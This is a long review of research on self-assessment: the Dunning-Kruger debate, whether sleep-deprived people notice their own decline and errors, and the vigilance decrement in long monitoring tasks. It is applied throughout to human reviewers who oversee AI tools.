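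Self-estimates can differ from scores because the scores depend partly on luck or because the estimates are vague. Luck distorts the results especially when researchers use a single score both to sort people into quarters and to calculate their errors. The Psychologist's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls this "double dipping". An unlucky score can put a student in the bottom quarter and also make them appear to have overestimated their performance.

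In *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008), Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Dunning and Kruger, tried to measure how much luck contributes to the effect. They asked 124 students to estimate their results straight after a psychology exam marked out of 40. The bottom quarter scored 22.2 on average and estimated 30.4, while the top quarter scored 34.8 and estimated 32.9. The top quarter therefore scored 12.6 points higher than the bottom quarter but estimated only 2.5 points higher, a slope of about 0.2, where perfect insight would give a slope of 1.

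Scores on a second exam five weeks later correlated 0.50 with scores on the first, which suggests that about half of the variation in scores was temporary. The standard correction for unreliability divides the slope by this correlation, which raises the slope to about 0.4. After the correction, the bottom quarter's overestimate fell only from 8.4 to 7.2 points, or by about 5 percentile points from 49. The top quarter's underestimate almost vanished, falling from 1.7 points to 0.2.

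The result held in a less academic setting. At a debate tournament where nobody learned the results until six rounds were over, the weakest quarter of debaters thought they had won 59% of their debates but had won 22%. Judges' scores had a reliability of 0.85, higher than that of exam marks. The weakest debaters overestimated these scores by 2.0 points, or 1.9 after correcting for the scores' unreliability.

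This is good evidence that bad luck isn't the main cause. It is much weaker evidence against the other half of Krueger and Mueller's argument, that everyone's self-estimates are vague. In the worked example with no insight, the slope is zero, and the correction would divide it by 0.5, which still gives zero. The whole 52.5-point error would remain, although nobody in the example knows themselves better than anyone else does. *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (McIntosh and Della Sala, 2022) illustrates the general point with height and weight, which researchers can measure almost perfectly but which still show regression because tall people aren't always heavy.

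The same limit applies to a study by Feld and colleagues that Dunning (2022) cites in reply to the critics in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*. The study grouped economics students by their earlier grades instead of by their score on the exam they were predicting, so that no score was used twice. The pattern became somewhat weaker but remained. Using separate measures prevents luck on the exam from affecting both the grouping and the gap between predicted and actual scores, but it doesn't make students' vague self-estimates more precise.

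Ehrlinger and colleagues also tested whether weak performers know they did badly but won't admit it. They offered some of the 57 students in a logic experiment $100 for estimating their number of correct answers exactly. Nobody won the money, and the offer made neither the group as a whole nor the weakest quarter more accurate. In another study, 46 people at a shooting competition took a test of gun safety and knowledge, and a smaller reward if anything made the weakest more overconfident. These studies are small, but they count against vanity as the main explanation. Rewarding overseers for candid self-ratings might not be enough to make the ratings more accurate.

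### Does insight really vary with skill?

Everyone in the worked example has equal insight, whereas the dual-burden account is that weak performers have less. Researchers need to look at more than the average error in each quarter of performers to distinguish between the two.

Gignac and Zajenkowski proposed two tests in a 2020 article titled "The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact". Both use the line that best fits a plot of people's self-estimates against their measured ability. If weak performers have less insight, their self-estimates should scatter more widely around the line, which a statistical test can detect. The line should also be flatter among weak performers, whose estimates barely follow their ability, and steeper among strong ones. If everyone has equal insight and people are generally optimistic, the line should be straight and the scatter even. In a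 sample of community members, Gignac and Zajenkowski found much less support for the effect than there was in the 1999 paper.

Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, applied the same approach to a nationally representative British birth cohort and did find the effect. They combined 18 ability tests taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, which reduces the role of luck on any one day. The self-assessments came from the children's views of their schoolwork and of how clever they were. Children form such views over years, with the help of marks and teachers' comments, which is rather different from judging a piece of work they have just finished.

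A bend in the line needn't come from differences in insight either. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, point out that marks have a minimum and a maximum. A student who usually gets 97 out of 100 can guess much too low but only slightly too high, and the opposite is true near zero. In their model, a student's prediction is the actual grade plus random noise, kept within the limits of the scale. All students in the model have the same insight, yet weak students overestimate on average and strong ones underestimate.

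Magnus and Peresetsky fitted the model to data from 665 economics students in Moscow, who predicted their statistics grade halfway through the exam and earned a bonus point for coming within three marks. They report a near-perfect fit and conclude that the pattern needs no psychological explanation. That conclusion seems too strong. Their standard estimate of the noise was about 13 marks, and with it the fitted curve departed from the data at high grades. They got the close match by choosing values to fit the observed curve, which raised the noise to about 30 marks. A model that can reproduce the curve without differences in insight shows that the curve doesn't require such differences, but they could still exist.

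### Jansen's model and the size of the difference

Jansen and colleagues built their model of self-assessment to test the dual-burden account. They recruited about 4,000 people for each of two online studies, one using Kruger and Dunning's grammar questions and the other their logic questions. The analyses included 3,515 and 3,543 participants, respectively.

In the model, a person's chance of answering a question correctly is

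p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the person's ability and β is the difficulty of the question. Since the person's impression of whether they were right is mistaken with probability ε, the chance that they believe they were right is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Ignoring a further term for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, suppose ε is 0.4. Someone who gets 90% of questions right will believe they were right on 58% of them, and someone who gets 30% right will believe it on 46%. The 60-point gap in their scores shrinks to 12 points in their impressions. With evidence this poor, people rely mostly on their prior belief about their ability. If that belief is optimistic, weak performers overestimate themselves a lot and strong performers are only slightly off, even though ε is the same for everyone.

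Jansen and colleagues compared that version, which uses the same ε for everyone, with one in which ε falls as scores rise, so that weak performers misjudge more of their answers, as the dual-burden account holds. The second version fitted the data better in both studies. For grammar, the best single value of ε was 0.40, while in the second version ε fell from 0.45 for someone with no correct answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score. For logic, the best single value was 0.45, and the varying ε fell from 0.50 to 0.35.

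The statistical evidence for the varying version is strong. The Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower, favoured it by 29 points for grammar and 49 for logic. Dunning cites this as support for the original account. McIntosh and Della Sala answer that what this version adds explains only a small part of the pattern, at the extremes of ability, and that the two versions look the same when the results are plotted by quartile.

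Both sides are right about the numbers. Letting ε vary reduced the model's squared error by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic, and detecting that improvement took thousands of participants. The difference in insight is probably real, but most of the pattern would appear without it. The fitted values also suggest that strong performers aren't especially perceptive, since even someone with a perfect score would misjudge each answer about a third of the time. However, Jansen and colleagues inferred these values from one overall estimate per person and didn't ask about individual answers.

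### Measuring confidence answer by answer

In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) gave 151 students and graduates puzzles in which they chose which of two shapes completed a grid. The researchers measured skill on 48 puzzles, then measured performance and confidence on 90 different ones. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after every answer. At the end, they ranked themselves against other students and estimated their overall score.

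The Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared in self-rankings, with a correlation of −0.57 between skill and error. When participants estimated their overall scores, they guessed too low on average. Strong performers underestimated by more than weak performers overestimated, which reverses the usual imbalance. Regression to the mean combined with a general bias predicts this reversal, because the direction of the bias determines whether strong or weak performers look less accurate.

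Metacognitive sensitivity, calculated from the confidence ratings, rose with performance (correlation 0.66). Metacognitive efficiency, which takes performance into account, was not clearly related to performance (correlation −0.13). Weak performers had poorer information about which answers were right but seemed to use what they had as well as anyone else. They were also less confident than strong performers.

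To see what produced the pattern, McIntosh and colleagues used path analysis, which divides a correlation among the routes that might explain it. The route through performance alone had a strength of −0.69. The routes through the confidence measures added up to +0.15, which slightly weakened the pattern. The researchers conclude that their results refute the dual-burden account.

For this task, the results count heavily against the claim that poor insight causes the pattern. The finding about efficiency is a little weaker than it looks. Rahnev's tests of these measures showed that efficiency estimates from about 100 judgments are unreliable, and dividing by performance tends to lower their correlation with performance. A modest advantage for strong performers could therefore have gone undetected, but probably not a large one.

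The claim that weak performers weren't overconfident is also open to argument. Participants who performed barely above chance had an average confidence rating of about 2.3 out of 4. McIntosh and colleagues call this appropriate because the best performers gave similar ratings to the answers they got wrong. A defender of the original account could say that people who are nearly guessing should choose 1. The ratings can't show which view is right because they weren't given as probabilities.

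The two sets of results are more compatible than the word "refute" suggests. The ε in Jansen's model corresponds to sensitivity, not efficiency, so both teams have evidence that weak performers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. McIntosh and colleagues add that this needn't involve a separate defect in self-monitoring, since poor performance limits sensitivity by itself.

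### Are the most able the most overconfident?

In *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* (*Psychological Review*, 2026), Dawson and de Meza mainly present a theory of why overconfidence evolved. They argue that it works as a credible signal of ability, because acting on an inflated view of oneself harms able people less than it harms others. Able people also gain more from having their ability recognised. The theory therefore implies that the most able people will be the most overconfident, contrary to the popular story that the least able are.

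According to the University of Bath, where Dawson works, the researchers reanalysed data from thousands of participants in large replications, using a statistical model that allowed for randomness both in people's test scores and in their predictions of those scores. Under this model, the classic Dunning–Kruger pattern disappeared and the most able participants tended to be the most overconfident.

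Allowing for both kinds of noise is sensible, but the reversal probably depends heavily on how the model treats noise in predictions. If overconfidence means estimated score minus true ability, it can increase with ability only if estimates rise faster than ability, which means a slope above 1. In the psychology exam described earlier, correcting for luck brought the slope to about 0.4, so a reversal needs a much larger adjustment. It also comes from a single analysis, by researchers whose theory it supports. For now, the analysis gives reason to doubt that weak performers are uniquely deluded, but less reason to believe that strong performers are.

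### Failing without knowing it

Dunning replies that, whatever produces the pattern, the lowest scorers really are mistaken about themselves. Among more than 1,100 medical students on an obstetrics and gynaecology rotation, those who got a D+ or lower in the final exam had expected a B− on average. That gap gives patients reason to worry even if regression explains it.

Dunning gives the example of a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation. Of the 36 who failed the assessment, only three realised they had failed. After watching a video of their own performance, 17 of the 36 did.

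This is less clear evidence for the dual-burden account than it seems. If nearly everyone in the class assumed they had passed, the failing students would be wrong more often even if they had as much insight as the passing students. The effect of the video is more informative. Fourteen more students recognised their failure when they could watch themselves, so they must have known enough to see what was wrong but missed it while performing. The other 19 still didn't see it, which fits the dual-burden account better. Reviewing a record of their decisions might therefore help some overseers see problems they couldn't notice at the time.

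It is also unclear how many weak performers badly misjudge their ability, because an average for a whole quartile hides the variation within it. One critic, writing for Social Science Space, classifies nearly 80% of unskilled students as having judged their ability fairly well. That share depends on how much error counts as "fairly well". Dunning objects to a similar analysis by Nuhfer and colleagues because it used categories as broad as more or less than 20 points overconfident.

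Dunning and his critics McIntosh and Della Sala agree that following a wrong rule in the belief that it is right can cause genuine overconfidence. Dunning describes a study that asked people what £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% compound interest. The answer is £265, but someone who thinks the money grows by £5 every year will say £200 and feel sure of it. People without a theory are more likely to know that they don't know. This is worrying for oversight, because an overseer who has absorbed an AI system's mistaken standard is in much the same position as someone following a wrong rule.

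### Different people at one moment

Nearly all of this evidence compares weak performers with strong ones at a single time. The main exception is Kruger and Dunning's training experiment, which tracked students as they improved. Right after training, students from the bottom quarter were better at the task but lowered their ranking of their own ability from the 55th percentile to the 44th, because they could now see their earlier mistakes. If the dual-burden account also holds in reverse, people who lose a skill might grow more satisfied with their work. The experiment didn't test that, and people who used to be good, unlike those who never were, can remember performing better.

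Two hypothetical offices each have four reviewers, whose accuracy in the morning is 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. All eight reviewers estimate their own accuracy at 80%. Both offices therefore show the Dunning–Kruger pattern, with the weakest reviewer overestimating by 20 points and the strongest underestimating by 10. By evening, everyone's accuracy has fallen by 10 points. The reviewers in one office notice the whole decline and now estimate 70%, while those in the other still estimate 80%. The morning figures are the same in both offices, so neither critics nor defenders of the effect could use them to tell which office would notice the decline.

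## Sleep-loss experiments: do tired people know how badly they perform?

Sleep-loss experiments can track one person's decline, unlike most Dunning–Kruger studies. Researchers keep volunteers awake or shorten their sleep, so they know what caused the impairment and when it began. Of the 28 studies in a 2021 review by Boardman and colleagues, 18 compared tired volunteers with themselves when rested, nine compared a tired group with a rested one, and one combined the two designs.

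*A meta-analysis of the impact of short-term sleep deprivation on cognitive variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined 147 tests from 70 articles on people who had gone up to 48 hours without sleep. Lapses of attention became much more common, but reasoning accuracy fell so little that the drop could be due to chance. A tired person who thinks they are reasoning as well as usual could therefore be right. A tired overseer may be more likely to overlook a problem than to reason badly about one they have seen.

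The experiments measure three things that are easy to confuse: how sleepy people feel, how well they think they scored, and whether they notice individual errors.

### Sleepiness levels off while lapses increase

Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, published as *The cumulative cost of additional wakefulness* (2003). They assigned 48 healthy adults to spend four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, or to go three days without sleep. The volunteers repeatedly did the psychomotor vigilance task, a test of sustained attention in which people press a button as soon as a signal appears on a screen. Those with four or six hours in bed had more and more lapses as the days passed, until they did as badly as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. But their ratings of their own sleepiness rose mostly at the start and then almost levelled off.

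This has at least two possible explanations. The volunteers may have got used to feeling sleepy, or they may have judged their state by the previous night and, since each night was equally short, had no reason to change their rating. Under either explanation, they could still have judged their performance accurately. Someone who gives the same sleepiness rating on day 4 and day 14 might still say, if asked, that they missed more signals on day 14.

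Bermudez, Klerman and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of Vigilant Attention and Cognitive Performance*, examined how well people's alertness ratings predict their performance at about the same time. They used data from 17 people who had lived for about three weeks without clocks or other time cues, on "days" of nearly 43 hours. This schedule separates the effects of time awake from those of the body clock. Eight participants could sleep for the equivalent of 8 hours in every 24, and the other nine for 5.6 hours.

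Self-rated alertness was the best single predictor of performance, ahead of time awake, accumulated sleep loss and the body clock, but it was still a poor guide on its own. Even when people's ratings were in the highest fifth, 56% of their vigilance tests included at least one lapse, which the researchers defined as a response slower than half a second. The figure was 92% when ratings were in the lowest fifth.

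People who gave the same alertness rating also performed very differently depending on how much sleep they had lost. In the lowest fifth of alertness ratings, the average reaction time was 0.57 seconds in the well-slept group and 2.59 seconds in the short-sleep group. Combining the ratings with accumulated sleep loss therefore predicted reaction times better than the ratings alone. Allowing for differences between individuals helped even more, raising the share of variation explained by alertness from 40% to 73%. An employer could learn more from an overseer's ratings by knowing how that person's past ratings had related to their performance.

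People in the short-sleep group noticed some of their decline. Their average alertness rating fell from 81 out of 100 in the first week to 53 in the third, while their average reaction time rose from 0.37 to 1.51 seconds. The well-slept group also slowed down, from 0.32 to 0.59 seconds, but rated their alertness almost the same (65 and 63). There was a lot of variation around these averages. The task displayed people's reaction times after each response, so they had evidence that they were slowing down, but they didn't have to use it when rating their alertness.

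Alertness ratings were especially misleading at night among people with a large sleep debt, even if they had woken only two to ten hours earlier. Bermudez and colleagues warn that night-shift workers who have recently slept may feel falsely reassured. They also describe a study by Leproult and colleagues in which people's alertness and performance fell at similar times, but how much their alertness fell was unrelated to how much their performance fell. People who rely on how alert they feel might know when their performance is getting worse without knowing by how much.

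### What happens to people's estimates of their scores

The psychologist Joseph Baranski and colleagues tested directly whether tired people can judge their own answers. In 1994 they had 16 men do mental arithmetic during 46 hours awake and rate their confidence after each answer. Sleep loss didn't change how well the men's confidence matched their accuracy. Baranski found the same in 2007 with 64 people who stayed awake for 28 hours. They were overconfident about general knowledge and well calibrated when comparing images or adding numbers, whether or not they had slept.

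Steady calibration is encouraging if the tired participants were less accurate, because their confidence must then have fallen to match. But sleep loss often makes people slower without making them much less accurate, and in that case steady calibration doesn't show whether they would have noticed a drop in accuracy.

Other studies asked people to estimate their overall score on a task. The table shows how sleep loss affected these estimates in five experiments, using the 2021 review's classifications.

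| Experiment | Participants | Hours awake | No clear effect of sleep loss | Effect of sleep loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baranski and Pigeau, 1997 | 41 | 64 | Mental addition | Perceptual comparison: too high after 54 hours |
| Blagrove and Akehurst, 2000 | 93 | 50 | – | Logical reasoning: further below the real score; abstract reasoning: more accurate |
| Baranski and colleagues, 2002 | 5 | 40 | Addition, perceptual comparison | Logical reasoning: too low; vigilance: too high |
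| Baranski, 2007 | 64 | 28 | General knowledge, addition, perceptual comparison | – |
| Boardman and colleagues, 2018 | 40 | 60 | Subtracting threes | Subtracting sevens: too low; vigilance: more accurate |

The 1997 and 2002 experiments also tested stimulants, including modafinil, so the drugs may have contributed to some of the overestimates. Five people are too few to conclude much about any task.

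*The ability to self-monitor cognitive performance during 60 h total sleep deprivation* (Boardman, Bei and colleagues, 2018) is the most informative of the five. The 40 adults had a rested day, stayed awake for 66 hours (with the last test at 60 hours), and then had two nights of eight hours' sleep. They took the vigilance task and an arithmetic task with three levels of difficulty, and reported how fast or accurate they had been. Their performance on both tasks fell during the sleep loss and improved after they slept.

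While sleep-deprived, participants judged their speed on the vigilance task accurately but overestimated how much their arithmetic had worsened. The harder the arithmetic, the more they exaggerated the decline. After the two recovery nights, they overestimated how much they had improved on the vigilance task. An overseer who returns to work after a weekend of good sleep could likewise overestimate how much their attention has recovered.

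People's accuracy in judging their own performance on the vigilance task may not carry over to oversight. In the version that Bermudez and colleagues used, people see their reaction time after every response, so they can report that they were slow after seeing a run of slow times. In a study of a week of simulated night shifts, Dorrian and colleagues (2003) found that people rated their performance more accurately on tasks that gave them feedback, which overseers often lack.

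In a 2000 study, Dorrian and colleagues asked tired people to predict their results on six measures before taking the tests. A single alertness rating correlated with all six predictions, but the predictions correlated with actual performance on only three. The participants seem to have based much of each prediction on how alert they felt, whatever the task.

### Mostly more cautious, with exceptions

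Boardman and colleagues' review found no consistent effect of sleep loss on how accurately people estimate their scores. Some studies found no change, and some found a change on one task but not another. On the 14 tasks where sleep loss made a difference, people's estimates became more cautious on nine and more inflated on five. The more cautious estimates weren't always more accurate, since on six of those nine tasks people began to underestimate themselves or did so by more than before.

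The review also included a meta-analysis of seven studies. On average, people underestimated their performance whether or not they had slept. They did so slightly less when sleep-deprived, though that difference may have been due to chance. The meta-analysis included none of the studies in which sleep loss made people overestimate themselves, because their published reports lacked the necessary data. It therefore can't show whether tired people generally underestimate themselves.

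Four further studies compared people's performance with their self-ratings on a simple scale after one night of two to four hours' sleep. The ratings correlated with performance in some studies but not in others, though in all four they changed in the expected direction after short sleep. These findings are compatible, because if everyone gets worse by a similar amount and says so, the average rating falls, but the ratings may still be a poor guide to who is performing worse than whom. The correlations are also very uncertain because the studies were small; two had 10 and 12 participants. In one of the four, by Smith and colleagues, the people who performed worst assessed themselves most accurately, the reverse of the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

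None of the 28 studies controlled for metacognitive bias or for task performance, although sleep loss can change both. Boardman and colleagues recommended that later studies collect confidence ratings after every answer and use measures such as meta-d′.

### Insight or expectation

Tired people may lower their self-ratings only because they know they have lost sleep. *Mild to moderate partial sleep deprivation is associated with increased impulsivity* reports that participants who had slept less than usual made more effort on an attention test, performed worse and rated their performance as worse. The paper concludes that they were aware of their decline, but it overlooks that they would have given the same ratings if they had simply assumed they were doing badly.

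Suppose three reviewers stay up all night. Their accuracy falls by 2, 10 and 18 points, and each lowers their estimate of their own accuracy by 10 points because they think a night without sleep has that effect. The average estimate falls by as much as the average accuracy, so the group appears to have perfect insight. But the first reviewer overestimates their decline by 8 points and the third underestimates theirs by 8, and no one could tell which reviewer made which error from the estimates or the changes in them.

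If tired people sense their own decline, those whose performance drops more should lower their self-ratings more, and ratings should fall furthest on the tasks that suffer most. If they instead rely on a general belief that tiredness impairs performance, their ratings should fall by about the same amount regardless of how much they decline or which task they do.

The largest recent experiment partly tests whether tired people know how badly they perform. In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements*, Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 182 people to a night without sleep or a normal night. The next day, everyone took five short smartphone tests on three occasions. After each test, they answered "How did you perform on the test?" on a scale from 1 to 9.

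The sleep-deprived group rated themselves lower than the rested group did. Across all tests, 51% of their ratings were at or above the overall median, compared with 68% in the rested group. They also performed worse on most tests, so as a group they were right to be more pessimistic.

But their pessimism didn't follow their performance closely. On the working-memory test, both groups had a median score of 80% at every session, but 63% of the rested group's ratings were at or above the median, compared with 45% of the sleep-deprived group's. On the Stroop test, where people name the colour of a word's letters while ignoring its meaning, the gap was 15 points, although an earlier analysis of the same data had found no impairment. The gap was just as large on the simple attention test, where sleep loss did impair performance. A general belief that tired people do worse would produce about this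 pattern. However, the working-memory score came from only ten questions, so it could have missed a small decline that participants felt.

Sundelin and colleagues also checked how often people placed themselves on the correct side of the median for their performance. Guessing would achieve about 50%. The sleep-deprived group managed 55% and the rested group 59%. If ratings and scores were both normally distributed, the chance of being on the correct side would be

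P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation between them and arcsin gives an angle in radians. The two percentages would then correspond to correlations of only about 0.16 and 0.27.

The probability that sleep loss reduced this accuracy by more than 10 percentage points was below 1%, but the researchers acknowledge that the rested group's accuracy was so close to chance that it had little room to fall. Their measure also required people to know how they compared with others. Someone who correctly noticed that they were doing worse than usual, and gave themselves a low rating, would be counted as wrong if they still did better than most. Some people may also have rated themselves generously because they thought they did well for someone who hadn't slept.

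Two further findings cited by Sundelin and colleagues support the expectation account. Sallinen and colleagues found that individuals' self-ratings were a poor guide to how much several nights of short sleep had impaired them. Nishimura and colleagues found that nurses on a night shift were more pessimistic about their reaction times, though their performance had not suffered much. The pessimism remained after the researchers accounted for how long the nurses had slept and been awake.

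People's expectations could also help explain why they underestimate their performance on some tasks and overestimate it on others when tired. If people expect the same moderate decline on every task, they will be too pessimistic about tasks that sleep loss barely affects and too optimistic about those it affects most. Sleep loss reduces reasoning accuracy only a little but impairs sustained attention a lot. In the small 2002 experiment by Baranski and colleagues, participants underestimated their logical reasoning and overestimated their vigilance. Blagrove and Akehurst also found that people underestimated their logical reasoning. The accurate vigilance estimates in the 2018 experiment fit this explanation less well, unless feedback during the task corrected participants' expectations.

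Participants in that experiment also overestimated their recovery, which supports the same conclusion. After two full nights of sleep, people have good reason to believe they are back to normal, and their self-ratings improved more than their reaction times did.

Tasks feel harder after a night without sleep, and that difficulty can lower people's confidence even without insight into their performance or an expectation that it will suffer. This could explain why participants exaggerated their decline most on the hardest arithmetic, where the extra effort would be most noticeable. Sundelin and colleagues note that their results can't separate this feeling of effort from a belief about how sleep loss affects performance.

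Some people can probably tell when tiredness is impairing their performance, especially on familiar tasks. Most laboratory tests are new to the participants, who have little idea of how they normally perform. Drivers have years of experience to compare with. Sundelin and colleagues cite work by Cai and colleagues in which drivers' awareness of their sleepiness and impaired driving predicted their actual impairment. An overseer who has reviewed code for years might also be better at noticing the effects of tiredness on their work than a student doing a memory test for the first time.

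After a sleepless night, expecting to perform worse may be a good enough basis for deciding whether to take a break. But people who supervise AI tools also report fatigue from the work itself, and if they have slept well, they may see no reason to expect a decline.

### Catching single errors

People who expect to do badly may still not know which of their answers are wrong, so their confidence in individual answers is a clearer test of insight. A few studies have measured this. After 35 hours awake, participants in a memory experiment by Harrison and Horne were more confident in their wrong answers than rested people were. Mathew and colleagues reported a similar result in 15 men after five nights of five hours' sleep. In a dissertation by Lust, people who had slept for only four hours recognised their correct responses as well as rested people did, but mistook errors for correct responses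 more often. For an overseer, this is more dangerous than doubting a correct decision, because people are unlikely to go back and correct a decision that seems right.

These results don't agree with Baranski's finding that calibration stayed steady. The reason isn't clear, though the studies used different tasks and measured different things. Aidman and colleagues found that the link between confidence and accuracy in medical decisions weakened during 42 hours awake, and Blagrove and Akehurst also found a weaker link in a test of eyewitness memory. But the link weakened only in some test sessions, with no obvious pattern. It would also be expected to weaken if people monitored themselves as well as before and only their performance had fallen.

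Most research on single errors has used brain recordings instead. Researchers record electrical activity from the scalp while volunteers do a fast, simple task, such as pressing a button to show which way an arrow points while ignoring the arrows on either side. They then average the activity after wrong presses and compare it with the activity after correct ones.

The error-related negativity (ERN) is a brief negative dip in the brain's electrical activity about 100 milliseconds after a mistake. It occurs whether or not the person notices the mistake, so researchers treat it as a sign of unconscious error detection. The error positivity (Pe) is a slower positive wave about 200 to 400 milliseconds after the mistake. It is larger when the person notices the mistake, and sometimes appears only then, so researchers treat it as a sign of awareness.

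Sleep loss tends to shrink both the ERN and the Pe. In the 2021 review, six of ten studies found a smaller ERN and five of nine found a smaller Pe, while one found a larger Pe. A meta-analysis of seven studies found both signals smaller on average. A more recent review, *Neurophysiology of Sleep-Deprivation Part 1*, also describes a weaker ERN in many studies but more variable results for the Pe. Ordinary short sleep may have a similar effect. *The relationship between naturalistic sleep variation* (2018) tracked 60 students for a week and found a smaller ERN in those who averaged less than seven hours a night, although students who sleep less may differ from the others in many other ways.

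A smaller Pe doesn't necessarily mean that people notice fewer of their mistakes. Researchers usually average the signal over all errors, noticed and unnoticed, so it could also shrink because the response to each noticed error is weaker. Variable timing could shrink it too. If awareness comes 250 milliseconds after some errors and 350 after others, the waves don't line up, and their average is flatter than any single one. A tired person may also notice an error but care less about it. Murphy, Richard and colleagues raised this possibility in the title of a 2006 paper, "I know what I am doing, but do I care?" They had found a smaller Pe and an unchanged ERN in 17 women after about 20 hours awake.

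Whether people correct their errors is a better sign of awareness than the Pe, a brain signal linked to noticing errors. In two small experiments by Hsieh and colleagues, with 16 people each, volunteers who had missed a night's sleep corrected fewer of their mistakes. In one experiment the Pe hardly changed, so it alone would have suggested that awareness was intact. Corrections are an imperfect measure too, because someone can notice a mistake but be too slow or unmotivated to fix it.

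None of the studies in the 2021 review asked people to report each error as they noticed it. *Awareness of errors is reduced by sleep loss* (Boardman, Cross and colleagues, 2024) measured people's awareness of their errors directly while recording their brain activity. In one experiment, 14 people missed a whole night's sleep, which had no detectable effect on their awareness or on either of the two brain signals measured. In the other, 27 people slept too little for several nights. They noticed fewer of their errors, took longer to notice them and had a smaller error positivity (Pe), one of the two brain signals.

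This is the clearest evidence so far that lost sleep can make people less aware of their mistakes. It doesn't establish that several short nights are worse than one sleepless night, because 14 people are too few to rule out an effect and the two conditions came from separate experiments. If the difference is real, it fits Van Dongen's finding that people adjust to chronic short sleep while their performance keeps falling. The effect may also be larger outside the laboratory. Asking people to report their errors probably makes them watch more carefully, and an overseer approving one command after another usually gets no such reminder.

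Even this experiment involved slips, which are easier to notice than errors of judgment. An overseer who misreads a flawed piece of code and approves it would first have to notice that their attention had lapsed, and sleep loss seems to make this harder too. In *Sleepless Night, Restless Mind*, researchers interrupted people during a visual search task to ask whether their minds had wandered and whether they had been aware of it. Sleep-deprived people reported more mind-wandering and less awareness of it. A more demanding search reduced mind-wandering in rested people but not in sleep-deprived people.

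## Lapses of attention during long monitoring tasks

Attention also lapses in people who have slept well. People watching for rare events, such as weapons in X-rayed luggage, tend to miss more of them as the session goes on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it can appear within minutes. After approving hundreds of harmless commands, an overseer might similarly be more likely to miss a harmful one.

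### From a two-hour clock test to a nine-minute one

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) recounts that their performance dropped after half an hour. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging the observers to be especially attentive made no difference.

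Modern versions are much shorter. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026), students watched zeros, Ds and backward Ds flash up for 40 milliseconds each, about one a second, and pressed the space bar only when they saw a zero. Each block of 90 characters contained 15 zeros. After each block, about half the students saw their accuracy score, while the others saw only a countdown to the next block.

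In the first experiment, 595 students did five blocks over nine minutes. The fitted trends imply that students without feedback detected about 13 percentage points fewer zeros in the last block than in the first, while those with feedback detected about 2 points fewer. A second experiment with 99 students ran for 18 minutes, and the corresponding drops were about 23 and 7 points. In a third, with 281 students at a more selective university, detection also declined, but feedback didn't reduce the decline.

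### Why misses are hard to notice

A drop of 13 points means missing about two more zeros out of 15. These misses are hard to notice because overlooking a zero involves no action, unlike pressing the wrong key. People might work out that they were missing more if they counted their key presses and knew that every block had the same number of zeros. Overseers usually can't do this because they don't know how many defects the AI system's work contains. If they find fewer than they did in the morning, they may be missing more, or the work may have improved.

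People may sense some misses more easily than others. Since the early 1960s, researchers have used signal detection theory to ask whether people become worse at telling signals from non-signals or just more reluctant to report a signal. Early results conflicted, and Klein and Feltmate describe a dispute that continues today. They also discuss a third possibility, that people stop attending to the display for a while, which would look like a mixture of the other two in the data. An observer who has become reluctant to report may still feel some doubt about a signal they let pass, but one whose attention had wandered probably won't.

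### What people report as detection falls

People often report feeling tired and stressed after a vigilance task. *Self-control enhances vigilance performance in temporally irregular tasks* describes numerous studies that used a standard workload questionnaire, and notes that performance tends to be worse when the task places a heavier load on the observer. This is better evidence of which tasks are hard than of whether people notice their own decline.

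In their third experiment, Robison and colleagues asked students to rate their motivation before the task, halfway through and at the end. Motivation was lowest at the end, when detection had also fallen, and more motivated students performed better in all three experiments. But the students didn't estimate how many zeros they had missed, so a bored student may still have believed they were catching every one.

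Tiredness might give overseers an early warning. The Institute of Medicine's *Monitoring Metabolic Status* (2004) notes that people who lose sleep often feel sleepy and fatigued before their performance drops, although sleepiness ratings can level off over several nights of short sleep while lapses keep increasing.

Robison and colleagues suggest that people may not realise their performance is slipping, and that feedback makes up for this. Their third experiment was meant to test this idea but couldn't, because feedback had no effect. Some earlier studies found that false feedback, unrelated to how people were doing, improved performance. False feedback can't have informed anyone of a real decline, so at least some of the benefit must come from something else.

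Asking overseers now and then to rate their own performance might keep them more attentive, even if their ratings aren't accurate. Robison and colleagues cite work by Warm and colleagues in which such self-ratings reduced the decline about as much as objective feedback did. This result contradicts the view that self-monitoring uses up the same limited mental resources as the task and should therefore make the decline steeper.

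### Lapses people catch and lapses that only a probe finds

Research on mind-wandering comes closer to measuring whether people notice their lapses. *A primer on meta-awareness of mind wandering in schizotypy and schizophrenia* (Garg, Watt and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "tuning out", when people know they have stopped thinking about the task, from "zoning out", when they don't know until they catch themselves or something alerts them.

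Researchers study mind wandering in two ways. In the self-caught method, participants press a key whenever they notice that their mind has wandered. In the probe-caught method, researchers interrupt participants at unpredictable moments and ask what they were just thinking about, which can reveal lapses the participants hadn't noticed. Some researchers also ask directly whether participants were aware of the lapse. In *Absence without leave or leave without absence*, participants could answer that they had been thinking about other things "but I just noticed that now".

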